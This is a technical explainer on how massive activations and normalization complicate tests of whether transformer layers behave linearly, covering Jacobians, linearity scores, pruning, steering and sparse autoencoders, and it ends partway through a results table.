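# Testing local linear models of transformer layers when a few coordinates are extremely sensitive

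## Local linear models, normalization and massive activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps one long vector of numbers for each token, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer is a nonlinear function of thousands of variables, and nobody can tell from its weights how it will react to a change in its input. A common shortcut is to approximate the layer near one chosen input with a linear map, which works only for small enough changes to that input. In many language models it is hard to say what counts as small, because a few of the numbers in these vectors are thousands of times larger than the rest.

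### The layer update and its Jacobian

Researchers call the vector for each token the residual stream, a framing that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If h is the residual stream as it enters a layer, it leaves the layer as

h′ = h + f(h)

where f(h) is the layer contribution, the part that the layer adds. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, analysed as a system evolving from layer to layer, h has 4,096 coordinates and there are 32 layers. LLaMA2-7B, an older model that supplies most of the numbers below, has the same width and depth. The formula hides one thing: every layer contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, so f at one token also depends on the vectors at other tokens. For now, hold those fixed.

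Write F(x) = x + f(x) for the whole layer. Its Jacobian J at a state x is the matrix of first derivatives, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes with input coordinate j. The local linear model is the approximation

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + Jδ

for a perturbation δ, and the remainder is its error, F(x + δ) − F(x) − Jδ. The derivative of x with respect to itself is the identity matrix I, so J equals I plus the Jacobian of the contribution, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) notes for each step inside a layer. Part of any layer's response is therefore linear for free.

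A made-up layer with two coordinates shows how this works. Let the contribution be f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁x₂, x₁²), so that F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂ + x₁²). At the state (1, 2) the output is (3, 3). The first row of the Jacobian is (1 + x₂, x₁) = (3, 1) and the second is (2x₁, 1) = (2, 1). Four perturbations then give:

| Perturbation δ | Linear prediction | True output | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | (3.4, 3.3) | (3.41, 3.31) | (0.01, 0.01) |
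| (1, 1) | (7, 6) | (8, 7) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (6, 5) | (6, 6) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |

Making the perturbation ten times larger makes the remainder a hundred times larger. This is usually true of smooth functions, because the first term a linear model leaves out is quadratic. The linear model is exact for perturbations of any size along x₂, but its error grows quickly along x₁. The validity radius is the largest perturbation in a given direction for which the remainder stays under a stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, it is 0.1 along x₁ and infinite along x₂. The validity radius therefore depends on direction even in this toy layer, and a layer with 4,096 coordinates has many more directions along which it can vary.

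### What people use local linear models for

Local linear models can be used to trace how a perturbation spreads through depth. By the chain rule, multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the linear response of the whole stack. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) reports exact Jacobians for three models on 1,000 text samples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that carry most of the response, fell from about 436 for the last layer alone to 6.7 of a possible 4,096 for all 32 layers together. This result applies to vanishingly small perturbations. Whether the response to a perturbation of practical size is also confined to about seven directions depends on each layer's remainder, which the product of Jacobians leaves out.

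Steering a model means adding a vector to its residual stream while it generates text, for example to make the output less toxic. This is a more demanding use of the linear approximation, because the vector has to be big enough to change what the model writes, and the remainder therefore matters directly. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) replaces each layer with its local linear model, then uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering, to calculate how strongly to steer at each layer. It linearizes around the average state over a set of example prompts and intervenes only at the final token.

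Pruning uses a different sort of linear map, one that replaces whole layers. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, removed the most nearly linear layers of a model or replaced them with linear approximations. Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, replaced a run of consecutive layers with a single fitted matrix. LLaMA2-7B kept 92.5% of its average benchmark score with a quarter of the model removed this way and no retraining. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, evaluated about 53,000 pruned models and found that the best layers to remove depend on whether a linear map will replace them. The best choice is usually a single contiguous block, or close to it, if a map is used, but without a map it splits into separate runs once the cut is large enough.

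These pruning studies fit their matrices over many tokens, using least squares or a similar optimization, while a Jacobian is the derivative at one state. Neither a good fit over many tokens nor a Jacobian that predicts well at one of them is therefore evidence for the other.

### Where normalization sits

Nearly every transformer rescales its vectors before doing anything nonlinear with them. The older method is LayerNorm, which Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write as

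LayerNorm(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x, and γ and β are learned. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute, drops the mean and the bias:

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

Here d is the number of coordinates and g is a learned scale for each of them. In practice, implementations also add a tiny constant ε under the root, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its formula. Apart from the effect of ε, doubling every coordinate of x leaves the output unchanged. Doubling only one coordinate changes all of the outputs, because they share the same divisor.

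In the original transformer, normalization came after each addition to the residual stream (post-norm). Xiong and colleagues showed that at the start of training this produces large gradients near the output, and that moving normalization inside the branch (pre-norm) avoids the problem. Pre-norm is now the standard, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). A pre-norm layer of the Llama type computes

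a = h + Attention(RMSNorm(h))

h′ = a + FFN(RMSNorm(a))

where FFN is the feed-forward network, the part of the layer that works on each token separately. The layer contribution f(h) is the sum of the two additions. One more normalization comes after the last layer, just before the model predicts the next token.

Pre-norm transformers normalize the inputs to attention and the feed-forward network, but they don't rescale the residual stream itself between the first layer and the last. If a layer adds a huge number to one coordinate, the number stays there until a later layer subtracts it. Until then, every normalization divides all the other coordinates by a quantity that depends mostly on the huge one.

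### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few values in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. They call a value at one token and one coordinate a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a LLaMA2-7B hidden state qualify.

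| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median magnitude | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | The starting token, and the first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | The starting token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | The starting token, delimiters, and words such as "and" and "of" |

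*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) calls a token that carries massive activations a spike token. Whether a token becomes one depends far more on its position than on its meaning. Of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 vocabulary items, 31,887 became spike tokens when placed first in the sequence, and the share was above 98% in all seven models tested. The paper's explanation is that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt and keeps pushing it in the same direction. Spike tokens also tend to be attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the attention regardless of their meaning.

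Across the layers of a model, massive activations rise abruptly, stay nearly level and then fall. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues (2024) find that they first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Sun and colleagues (2026) trace the rise to the feed-forward network of layer 2 and the fall to that of layer 31, which adds values of similar size and opposite sign. Between the rise and the fall, each step typically changes these coordinates by an amount two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the values already there. Other models show the same pattern at different layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations first appear at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B.

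Researchers still dispute how the feed-forward network produces such numbers. Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a quadratic amplifier, which relies on one of the network's nonlinear gates behaving almost like the identity for spike tokens. Mao and colleagues checked six models and found this approximately true in only one. They instead trace the jump to a single coordinate of the normalized input, number 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where a value of about 8.8 at the first token produces outputs in the hundreds. They also prove that the output grows with the square of that coordinate once the coordinate is large. The response is quadratic in both accounts, so a linear model of the spike token is unlikely to work well at the layer where massive activations first appear.

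Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found no massive activations in OLMo-2 7B. They also note that in some models, such as Phi-2, the values build up over many layers, and that activations in Gemma-3 exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format. These differences depend partly on architecture. Some recent models also normalize the output of each step before adding it, a placement that *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) calls Peri-LN. When Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with that extra normalization, the largest activation dropped from 3,818 to 520, and language modelling improved slightly. So it is worth checking that a model has massive activations before designing a test around them. Where they exist, they can matter a great deal, as setting four of them to zero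 is enough to destroy LLaMA2-7B's output.

### Outlier dimensions are something else

Massive activations are easily confused with outlier dimensions, which are whole coordinates whose values are unusually large across many tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) makes the same distinction, using "outlier dimension" only for coordinates that are extreme on a majority of inputs, and links them to predicting frequent words.

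Sun and colleagues (2024) checked whether outlier dimensions overlap with the coordinates that hold massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They ran 100 sequences and counted a coordinate as an outlier if, in over 90 of them, its magnitude passed 6.0 in more than a quarter of the layers and for more than 6% of the tokens. This gave 10 outlier dimensions in the smaller model and 25 in the larger, and none of them held massive activations. This separation comes partly from the definitions, since a coordinate that is enormous at one or two tokens and ordinary elsewhere cannot pass a 6%-of-tokens test. The measurement does show that coordinates 1415 and 2533 are ordinary elsewhere, or at least not large often enough to count as outliers. It covers only two models from one family and one set of thresholds, so a different model should be checked separately.

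The difficulty of testing linear models depends on the token. A few coordinates are in the thousands at a spike token but have typical values at an ordinary token of the same sequence, where a different set may be moderately large.

### A running example

A spike token in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B has a state with 4,096 coordinates. In this example, two of them hold 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, the averages that Sun and colleagues (2024) measured over 100 sequences, with standard deviations of 141 and 83. The other 4,094 coordinates are the bulk. We assume that the bulk has a root-mean-square value of 1 to keep the arithmetic easy; the median magnitude that Sun and colleagues report is about 0.2.

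Everything from here on is calculated from those figures. The length of the state (the square root of the sum of squares) is about 2,969, while the bulk alone would have a length of 64. The root-mean-square value of the whole state is about 46.4. RMSNorm divides by this value before applying its learned scale, which turns the two massive values into about 55 and −32, and a typical bulk value of 1 into about 0.02. The assumption about the bulk hardly affects the divisor, which would still be 46.4 if the bulk were exactly zero.

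Both standard deviations are 5.5% of their means, as one would expect if the two values rise and fall together in a fixed ratio. Sun and colleagues (2026) list this pattern among the recurring properties of massive activations.

A test of a local linear model might use a perturbation of "1% of the state", meaning a vector of length about 30, in a random direction. Each coordinate then moves by about 0.46, which changes the larger massive value by 0.02%, far less than it normally varies between texts, but changes the bulk coordinates by 46%. If all 30 units go into a single bulk coordinate, it moves by about 30 times its usual size, whereas adding them to the larger massive value shifts it by about a fifth of one standard deviation. These are all 1% perturbations, but we have no reason to expect them to leave similar remainders.

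The same problem arises when scoring the result. On the plateau the layer passes the massive values through almost unchanged, so its output also has a length of about 2,969. Suppose a linear model predicts the two massive coordinates perfectly but has a 100% error on the bulk, the other 4,094 coordinates, which has a length of 64. Its error relative to the whole output is 64 divided by 2,969, or 2.2%. In squared terms, the model accounts for 99.95% of the output.

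## Decide which kind of linearity is being tested

Researchers who call a transformer layer "nearly linear" may mean any of four things:

- Global fit: one linear map turns the layer's inputs into its outputs with little error, over many tokens.
- Local prediction: the Jacobian at one state predicts how the output changes when the state changes slightly.
- Exact reproduction: a Jacobian computed with the layer's nonlinear parts frozen, multiplied by the input, gives back the output at that input.
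- Jacobian similarity: the Jacobians at different inputs resemble one another.

Pruning a layer needs a good global fit. Steering with a Jacobian needs local prediction, and also Jacobian similarity if the Jacobian comes from a different state than the one being steered. Single-variable functions are enough to show that no claim in this list implies the next, and that similar Jacobians don't guarantee much either.

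| Claim | A function for which it holds | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global fit | x + 0.01 sin(1000x), for x between −1 and 1 | A straight line explains over 99.9% of the variance. But the slope at 0 is 11, which predicts a change of 0.11 for a step of 0.01, and the true change is 0.0046. |
| Local prediction | x + 1 | The slope is right for steps of any size, but slope times input gives x, which misses the output by 1. |
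| Exact reproduction | x², written as x·x with one factor frozen | At 3 the frozen version is 3x, which gives the correct output of 9. The true slopes at 3 and −3 are 6 and −6. |
| Jacobian similarity | x + 0.01 sin(1000x), sampled every 2π/1000 | The slope is 11 at every sampled point, but the function rises at an average rate of 1. |

Local linear prediction works for every smooth function if the perturbation is small enough, so it is only worth testing with a stated perturbation size and error tolerance.

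### One linear map for many tokens

The best-known evidence for linearity concerns global fit. Razzhigaev and colleagues put the states that enter a layer in the rows of a matrix X and the states that leave it in the rows of Y. They subtract the average state from each, then divide each matrix by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get X̃ and Ỹ. The score is

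linearity score = 1 − min_A ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

where the minimum runs over all linear maps A. This is the share of the output's variance that the best linear map explains. It came out close to 1 for every transformer decoder they tested, including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models, with a headline figure of 0.99.

Much of this comes from the skip connection, which carries h over unchanged in h′ = h + f(h). If A copies the input, the only error is the layer's contribution, f(h). If that contribution is one tenth as long as the output after centring, the squared error is one hundredth of the output's squared length, so the layer scores at least 0.99 whatever f computes. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that contributions are small next to the residual stream, and that the score drops significantly when they fit the contribution alone.

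*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports results for each layer's contribution alone. In Mistral 7B, a linear map explained 17% of the contribution in the first layer, 45% in the sixth, 58% in the sixteenth and 93% in the last. In GPT-2, it explained about 95% at every depth. Salfati didn't subtract the average, so a contribution that is the same for every token counts as explained, which may make both models look more linear than they are. Even so, the middle layers of Mistral 7B look much less linear than 0.99 would suggest.

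The same issue affects later work that builds on the score. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fit a single linear map to all the layer-to-layer steps of a model, using prompts on one topic. In Qwen2.5-3B, the map explained about 99% of the variance at each interior step, almost none at the first step, and 73% at the last. They cite the 0.99 score reported by Razzhigaev and colleagues as independent corroboration.

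Kayal and Dashti also compared their map with a baseline that copies the input, predicting no change from one layer to the next. On five topics, the map had an average relative error of 0.190 and the baseline had 0.245. Because these errors are averages over layers, squaring them gives only a rough estimate of how much each method explains. By that estimate, copying explains about 94% of the squared length of the next state, and the fitted map about 96%. The map removes roughly 40% of the squared error that copying leaves, a real but modest improvement. The two studies agree largely because both include the skip connection, so their agreement is weak evidence about what layers add.

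A good shared map does not guarantee linearity near a single state, although Kayal and Dashti describe it as the stronger statement. The sine function in the table above is a counterexample, because a small, rapidly varying term can dominate the derivative while hardly affecting a fit over many inputs.

A fit across tokens also needs enough tokens. Least squares with 4,096 input coordinates can match any output exactly on 4,096 tokens or fewer, if their states are linearly independent. With 8,192 tokens, the number Salfati used, it would explain about half the variance of pure noise on the tokens used for the fit. Salfati added a penalty on large coefficients, which reduces this effect. Razzhigaev and colleagues use no penalty in their formula and evaluate the map on the same tokens they fit it to. Anyone who reuses the formula should fit the map on many more tokens than coordinates, or evaluate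 it on new tokens.

A more practical test is to replace a layer in the model with its linear map. In their pruning experiments, Razzhigaev and colleagues trained the linear maps to match the original layers' outputs. Replacing layers with these trained maps raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, less than simply removing the layers did. This shows that linear maps can be trained to replace some layers, but it leaves open whether the maps from the original least-squares fit were already good enough.

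Salfati's replacements show how much a global fit depends on its inputs. Replacing the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71. Replacing five layers in sequence raised it by 151, and the share of the contribution that the maps explained fell from 94% to 60%. Each replacement changes the states that reach later layers, so the later maps receive inputs that differ from those they were fitted on. *ReplaceMe* may have avoided this by fitting one matrix to a whole run of layers, which removes the intermediate states that could drift.

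Razzhigaev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on various tasks raised the score for the contribution alone in every model they checked, by 0.05 to 0.19 in Llama2-7B and by as much as 0.38 in OPT-1.3B. A base model's score may therefore not hold for its fine-tuned versions.

### Massive activations inflate the fit

A high score is suspect both because of the skip connection and because squared error gives the largest values the most weight, so a few spike tokens can dominate the error.

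Take the running example and suppose that the sample consists of texts of 128 tokens, each with one spike token. Subtracting the average state barely helps. The larger massive coordinate has an average of about 20 over all tokens, so the spike token still lies more than 2,500 above it. The squares of the two massive values add up to about 8.81 million. If the same coordinates are near zero at the other tokens, their combined variance is

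8.81 million × (1/128) × (127/128) ≈ 68,300

The 4,094 bulk coordinates each have a variance of about 1 (assuming they average zero), for a total of about 4,094. The massive coordinates therefore hold 94% of the variance, although 127 of every 128 tokens have no massive activations. This share depends heavily on the length of the texts and the assumed size of the bulk values. The last column repeats the calculation with a root-mean-square bulk value of 0.3, which is closer to the measured median.

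| Tokens per spike token | Share of variance in the massive coordinates | Share if the bulk value is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 94% | 99.5% |
| 1,024 | 68% | 96% |
| 4,096 | 34% | 85% |

On the plateau, these shares apply to the layer's output too. A map that copies the two massive coordinates and predicts the average for the other 4,094 scores about 0.94 on texts of 128 tokens and 0.34 on texts of 4,096 tokens, even though the layer and the map are the same. The linearity score uses the best possible map, so it must be at least this high. A score of 0.99 allows an error of up to 18% of the bulk's variance on the short texts and 1.5% on the long ones.

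Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect in a related setting. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a model's states from a small number of learned directions, and researchers usually judge it by the share of variance it explains. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, which they attribute to massive activations. The autoencoders rebuilt that direction almost perfectly. Writing w for its share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained everywhere else is then larger than the reported fraction by a factor of

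1/(1 − w)

This formula matched their measurements to within 0.2%. In the most extreme case, autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but did not explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The factor for Qwen below is their measurement, and the others are calculated from the formula.

| Model | Share of variance along one direction | Factor by which the reported error understates the rest |
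|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | about 890 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 4.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 3.3 |

The arithmetic for autoencoders also applies to a linear map from one layer to the next if the map gets the dominant direction right, which is easy on the plateau. Delisle and Tan also cut their texts at 128 tokens, and their 97% for Llama-3.1-8B is close to the 94% calculated above.

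Razzhigaev and colleagues describe centring the states but don't mention leaving out the first tokens. Spike tokens have therefore probably raised their scores for the LLaMA and GPT models, by an amount that depends on the length of their texts. It's hard to say how much this matters for their headline result, because the skip connection alone could produce a score near 0.99.

Dropping the first token isn't always enough. Delisle and Tan found that dropping it cut the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. A likely reason is that Qwen models have spike tokens at other positions too. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B sometimes has a second spike token, often a digit in one collection of texts and the first content word in another. Finding spike tokens by magnitude is safer than finding them by position.

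Whether a model appears to have massive activations can depend on which tokens are sampled. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum values of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, and needed hundreds of directions to explain most of its variance. In models with large activations in the middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance. The Llama result is what one would expect from a sample without the starting token, which could explain why it looks inconsistent with the 97% that Delisle and Tan found in a closely related model.

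Spike tokens can also lower a score. The autoencoders in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reconstructed massive activations poorly, and in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error. The study excluded those tokens before computing the variance explained. A score that includes such tokens can be too high or too low, depending on how well the approximation handles them, and in either case it is a poor measure of fit on the other tokens.

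Massive activations also make comparisons between layers less reliable, because they appear at some depths and not others. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found 93% to 94% of the variance along one direction at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at the last layer. A layer-by-layer plot of linearity can therefore partly reflect where massive activations occur. Kayal and Dashti report a very high score in the interior layers and lower scores at both ends, which is the profile this effect would produce. They don't say which token's state they use, and if it is the last token of each prompt, the effect is probably much weaker.

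Fitting only the layer's contribution solves this on the plateau, but not where massive activations appear or vanish, because the contribution is also massive there. A linear map can fit the layer that removes them just by multiplying two coordinates by −1. This might partly explain why Mistral 7B's last layer scored 93% in Salfati's tests, but checking that would require scoring the spike tokens separately.

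Preserving most of the variance also does not ensure that the model still predicts well. Salfati projected GPT-2's states in layers 3 to 8 onto their highest-variance directions. Eight of the 768 directions held about 95% of the variance, but keeping only those raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions preserved 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145.

This suggests reporting the error on the bulk separately, and token by token where possible, because an average hides differences between tokens. Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed that in some layers of OPT-1.3B a linear map fits most tokens well and a few very badly, and suggested that those few have a large influence on the model's behaviour. *LLM-Microscope* (2025), a later toolkit, scores individual tokens and finds that linearity correlates strongly with how much context a token's state holds.

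### A frozen Jacobian reproduces one output

The result in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) is about exact reproduction, although the title suggests local prediction. Golden computes a "detached Jacobian" by treating certain quantities as constants when taking derivatives: the divisor in RMSNorm, the output of the nonlinear gate in the feed-forward network, and the attention weights, which determine how much each token receives from the others. With these held constant, the remaining computation is linear in the input.

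The method works because each of these operations has the form

F(x) = M(x)x

where M(x) is a matrix whose entries depend on x. Freezing the matrix at a particular input x* gives the linear map M(x*)x, which equals F(x*) at x = x*. This holds by construction, however nonlinear F is. Golden found a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic, across several model families. Errors of that size are what rounding would produce, so the measurement mainly confirms that the code is correct and that the models have no bias terms to get in the way.

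The ordinary Jacobian contains something that the frozen one leaves out. When x changes by a small δ, the output changes by approximately

M(x*)δ + (the change in M)x*

and freezing M deletes the second term. The toy layer from the previous section shows what this does. The first coordinate of its contribution is x₁x₂, which equals 2 at the state (1, 2). Freezing x₁ gives the row (0, 1), and freezing x₂ gives the row (2, 0). Both reproduce the output of 2 exactly. For a step of (0.1, 0.1) the true change is 0.31. The ordinary Jacobian, (2, 1), predicts 0.30, while the frozen rows predict 0.1 and 0.2. So there can be several frozen Jacobians for the same layer, all exact at the input and all wrong about what happens next to it.

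With massive activations, the deleted term affects every coordinate. If the larger massive value in the running example rises by 10%, from 2,557 to 2,812, the RMSNorm divisor rises from 46.4 to 49.9. That coordinate's output then rises by only 2.3%, and the outputs of the other 4,095 coordinates shrink by 7%. A frozen RMSNorm keeps its divisor at 46.4, so it predicts a 10% rise in that coordinate's output and no change in the others.

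Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is nearly exact only at the input where it was computed and becomes extremely different a short distance away. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are tokens from a fixed list, with no possible inputs in between. That defence is fair if the question is how a given prompt produced a given output, but it doesn't apply to perturbations of the residual stream, which can take any value.

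Golden also tried the frozen matrix on prompts other than the one it was computed for. In a pilot, a matrix computed for a phrase about the Golden Gate made Qwen 3 8B describe a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrix carries a concept from one prompt to another. The pilot didn't measure how accurately the matrix predicts a layer's response, and the result could have occurred even with large errors.

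### Similar Jacobians at different inputs

Steering methods often compute one Jacobian per layer in advance and reuse it for every prompt, which saves a lot of computation. To justify this, Skifstad and colleagues compared Jacobians within each layer of Gemma-2-2B. They computed 50 per layer, each at a different input, and scored every pair.

Their score relies on the singular value decomposition, which describes a matrix as a list of input directions, the output direction that each one maps to, and a gain for each pair (the singular value). They keep only the m largest gains, with m much smaller than the number of coordinates. For Jacobians W and X, the score is

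sim(W, X) = ‖(U_W Σ_W)ᵀ U_X Σ_X‖_* / (‖Σ_W‖_F ‖Σ_X‖_F)

where U holds the output directions and Σ the gains, ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values and ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. A score of 1 means full agreement.

For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, they were more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. Skifstad and colleagues report similar patterns in Qwen and Llama models, and used random matrices as a baseline for chance agreement. The Jacobians clearly have something in common, but it's less clear that it's enough for one to replace another.

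Part of the problem is that the formula omits input directions. Two Jacobians that each have a single nonzero gain and share an output direction score exactly 1, even if they respond to perpendicular input directions. A perturbation along one Jacobian's input direction then moves the output under that Jacobian but has no effect under the other. A local linear model is supposed to predict how a layer responds to a given perturbation, and the score misses this difference.

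Weighting by gain also hides disagreement. Suppose m is 10 and two Jacobians share one output direction with a gain of 100, while their other nine directions are unrelated and have gains of 1. The score is then at least 0.999. This example is hypothetical, but Skifstad and colleagues do find that a few large gains dominate each Jacobian. A coordinate that is unusually sensitive at every input could supply the shared direction, but whether one does here is unknown. Massive activations at the start of the prompt are not an obvious explanation, because Skifstad and colleagues take Jacobians at the final token, which usually isn't a spike token.

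In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024), Aubry, Meng and colleagues used a stricter comparison, which Skifstad and colleagues later adapted. They left out the skip connection and checked whether the leading input and output directions of one Jacobian also fit another. They found agreement between tokens and between layers in trained models, but not in untrained ones. This is better evidence that layer contributions respond in similar ways at different inputs. However, the comparison covers only the leading directions (30 out of thousands in one of their main comparisons), and the agreement was less consistent for the effect of one token on another.

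Computing a Jacobian at some inputs and using it to make predictions at others directly tests whether it can be reused. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) did this across many layers at once in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. For each relation, such as the one between a musician and an instrument, they averaged the Jacobians from eight examples. They used the resulting linear map to predict the model's answer for new subjects from the subject's state in an earlier layer. The map recovered the right answer for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations, but it did much worse on others, such as the chief executive of a company, even though the model itself could answer correctly.

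The averaged Jacobian also underestimated the size of the change, so Hernandez and colleagues had to multiply it by a constant greater than 1. They connect this to layer normalization, which doesn't pass on changes in the scale of its input. Their main test only checks whether the top predicted word is correct, so a prediction can pass despite an error in magnitude that would matter a great deal for steering. Still, the study is a good example of how to test reuse, because it compares predictions with the model's outputs on inputs that weren't used in the fit.

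Skifstad and colleagues also measured error directly. In ten runs of their controller on Gemma-2-2B, the distance between the model's states and the intended ones stayed below a theoretical limit at every layer. The limit depends on a constant for how fast the remainder grows, which they took from the largest remainder observed in sampled runs. The result is reassuring, but the limit can be loose, and it applies to the controlled system as a whole, where a good controller corrects some of the linear model's errors.

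They then divide both the error and the limit by the average size of the activations at each layer. This makes layers comparable, but it can make a useless prediction look accurate. In the running example, a perturbation of 1% of the state has a length of about 30. Suppose the layer passes it on unchanged and a linear model predicts no change in the output. The error is then about 30, which is 1% of the state's length but 100% of the change the model should have predicted. The final token usually has no massive activations, so the distortion in their experiment is probably smaller, but any large, steady coordinate has the same effect.

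For local prediction, a better measure is the length of the remainder divided by the length of the true change:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x) − Jδ‖ / ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖

Predicting no change now gives an error of 100%, whatever the length of the state. The measure still gives the most weight to the coordinates that change most, so a response concentrated in one massive coordinate can hide errors in the bulk. Computing it separately for the massive coordinates and the bulk avoids this.

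## Find the near-constant coordinates and measure how sensitive they are

To score the massive coordinates and the bulk separately, we need to know which coordinates are massive, at which tokens and in which layers. The answer differs between models, even closely related ones. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds and found no overlap between their sets of three largest coordinates.

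### A procedure for finding them

1. Run the model on a sample of ordinary text and save the residual stream of every token after every layer.
2. Flag each massive activation (above 100 and about 1,000 times the median magnitude).
3. Group the flagged values by coordinate and by type of token (first token, delimiter, anything else), and compute the mean and standard deviation of each group.
4. Do this at every layer, noting where the values rise and fall.

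Sun and colleagues (2024) used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, which is probably enough. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) ran OLMo-1B on 1,000 text samples and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes in each. Nine weights appeared in every sample, and the full list stopped changing after about 100 samples.

The thresholds in step 2 are conventions, and some values are borderline. For example, the fifth-largest value that Sun and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B is 156.9, about 785 times the median. McClendon and colleagues point out that the fixed threshold fails for small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. They instead pick the largest coordinate at the attention sink, in the layer where the ratio of the largest magnitude to the median is highest. They also look for a gap in the ranking.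 LLaMA2-13B has an obvious gap between its second-largest value, 781, and its third-largest, 51. The small models that McClendon and colleagues trained had no clear gap, and for such models "massive" is a matter of degree.

Step 3 separates token types because spike tokens differ in scale. The four largest values in LLaMA2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The first is 1.69 times the second and the third is 1.68 times the fourth, as one would expect if the first two came from one spike token and the last two from another at about 31% of its scale. Pooling 2,622 and 802 would give a mean of 1,712 and a standard deviation of 910, making a coordinate that is nearly constant at each token look highly variable. Owen and colleagues average starting tokens and other tokens separately to handle such differences. They also found massive activations at ordinary words such as "cold" and "polished" in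 Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, so a search limited to first tokens and punctuation would miss some.

Repeating the procedure at every layer matters most for models whose largest values don't level off. In several Gemma models, Owen and colleagues saw these values keep growing from layer to layer, so a mean taken at one layer is wrong for the next.

Massive values are near-constant only relative to their own size. In absolute terms, the larger massive value in LLaMA2-7B varies about 470 times as much as a median-sized value, which has a standard deviation of 0.3.

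### Setting the values to zero or to their means

Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether massive activations matter by overwriting them during inference. They changed the values once, in the hidden state where they first appear (the output of layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and of layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), and let the remaining layers run as usual. They set the values either to zero or to their averages over 100 sequences from a separate collection of text. The last row for each model gives average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt.

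| Model and measure | Original | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, perplexity on WikiText | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B, perplexity on C4 | 7.85 | infinite | 7.86 |
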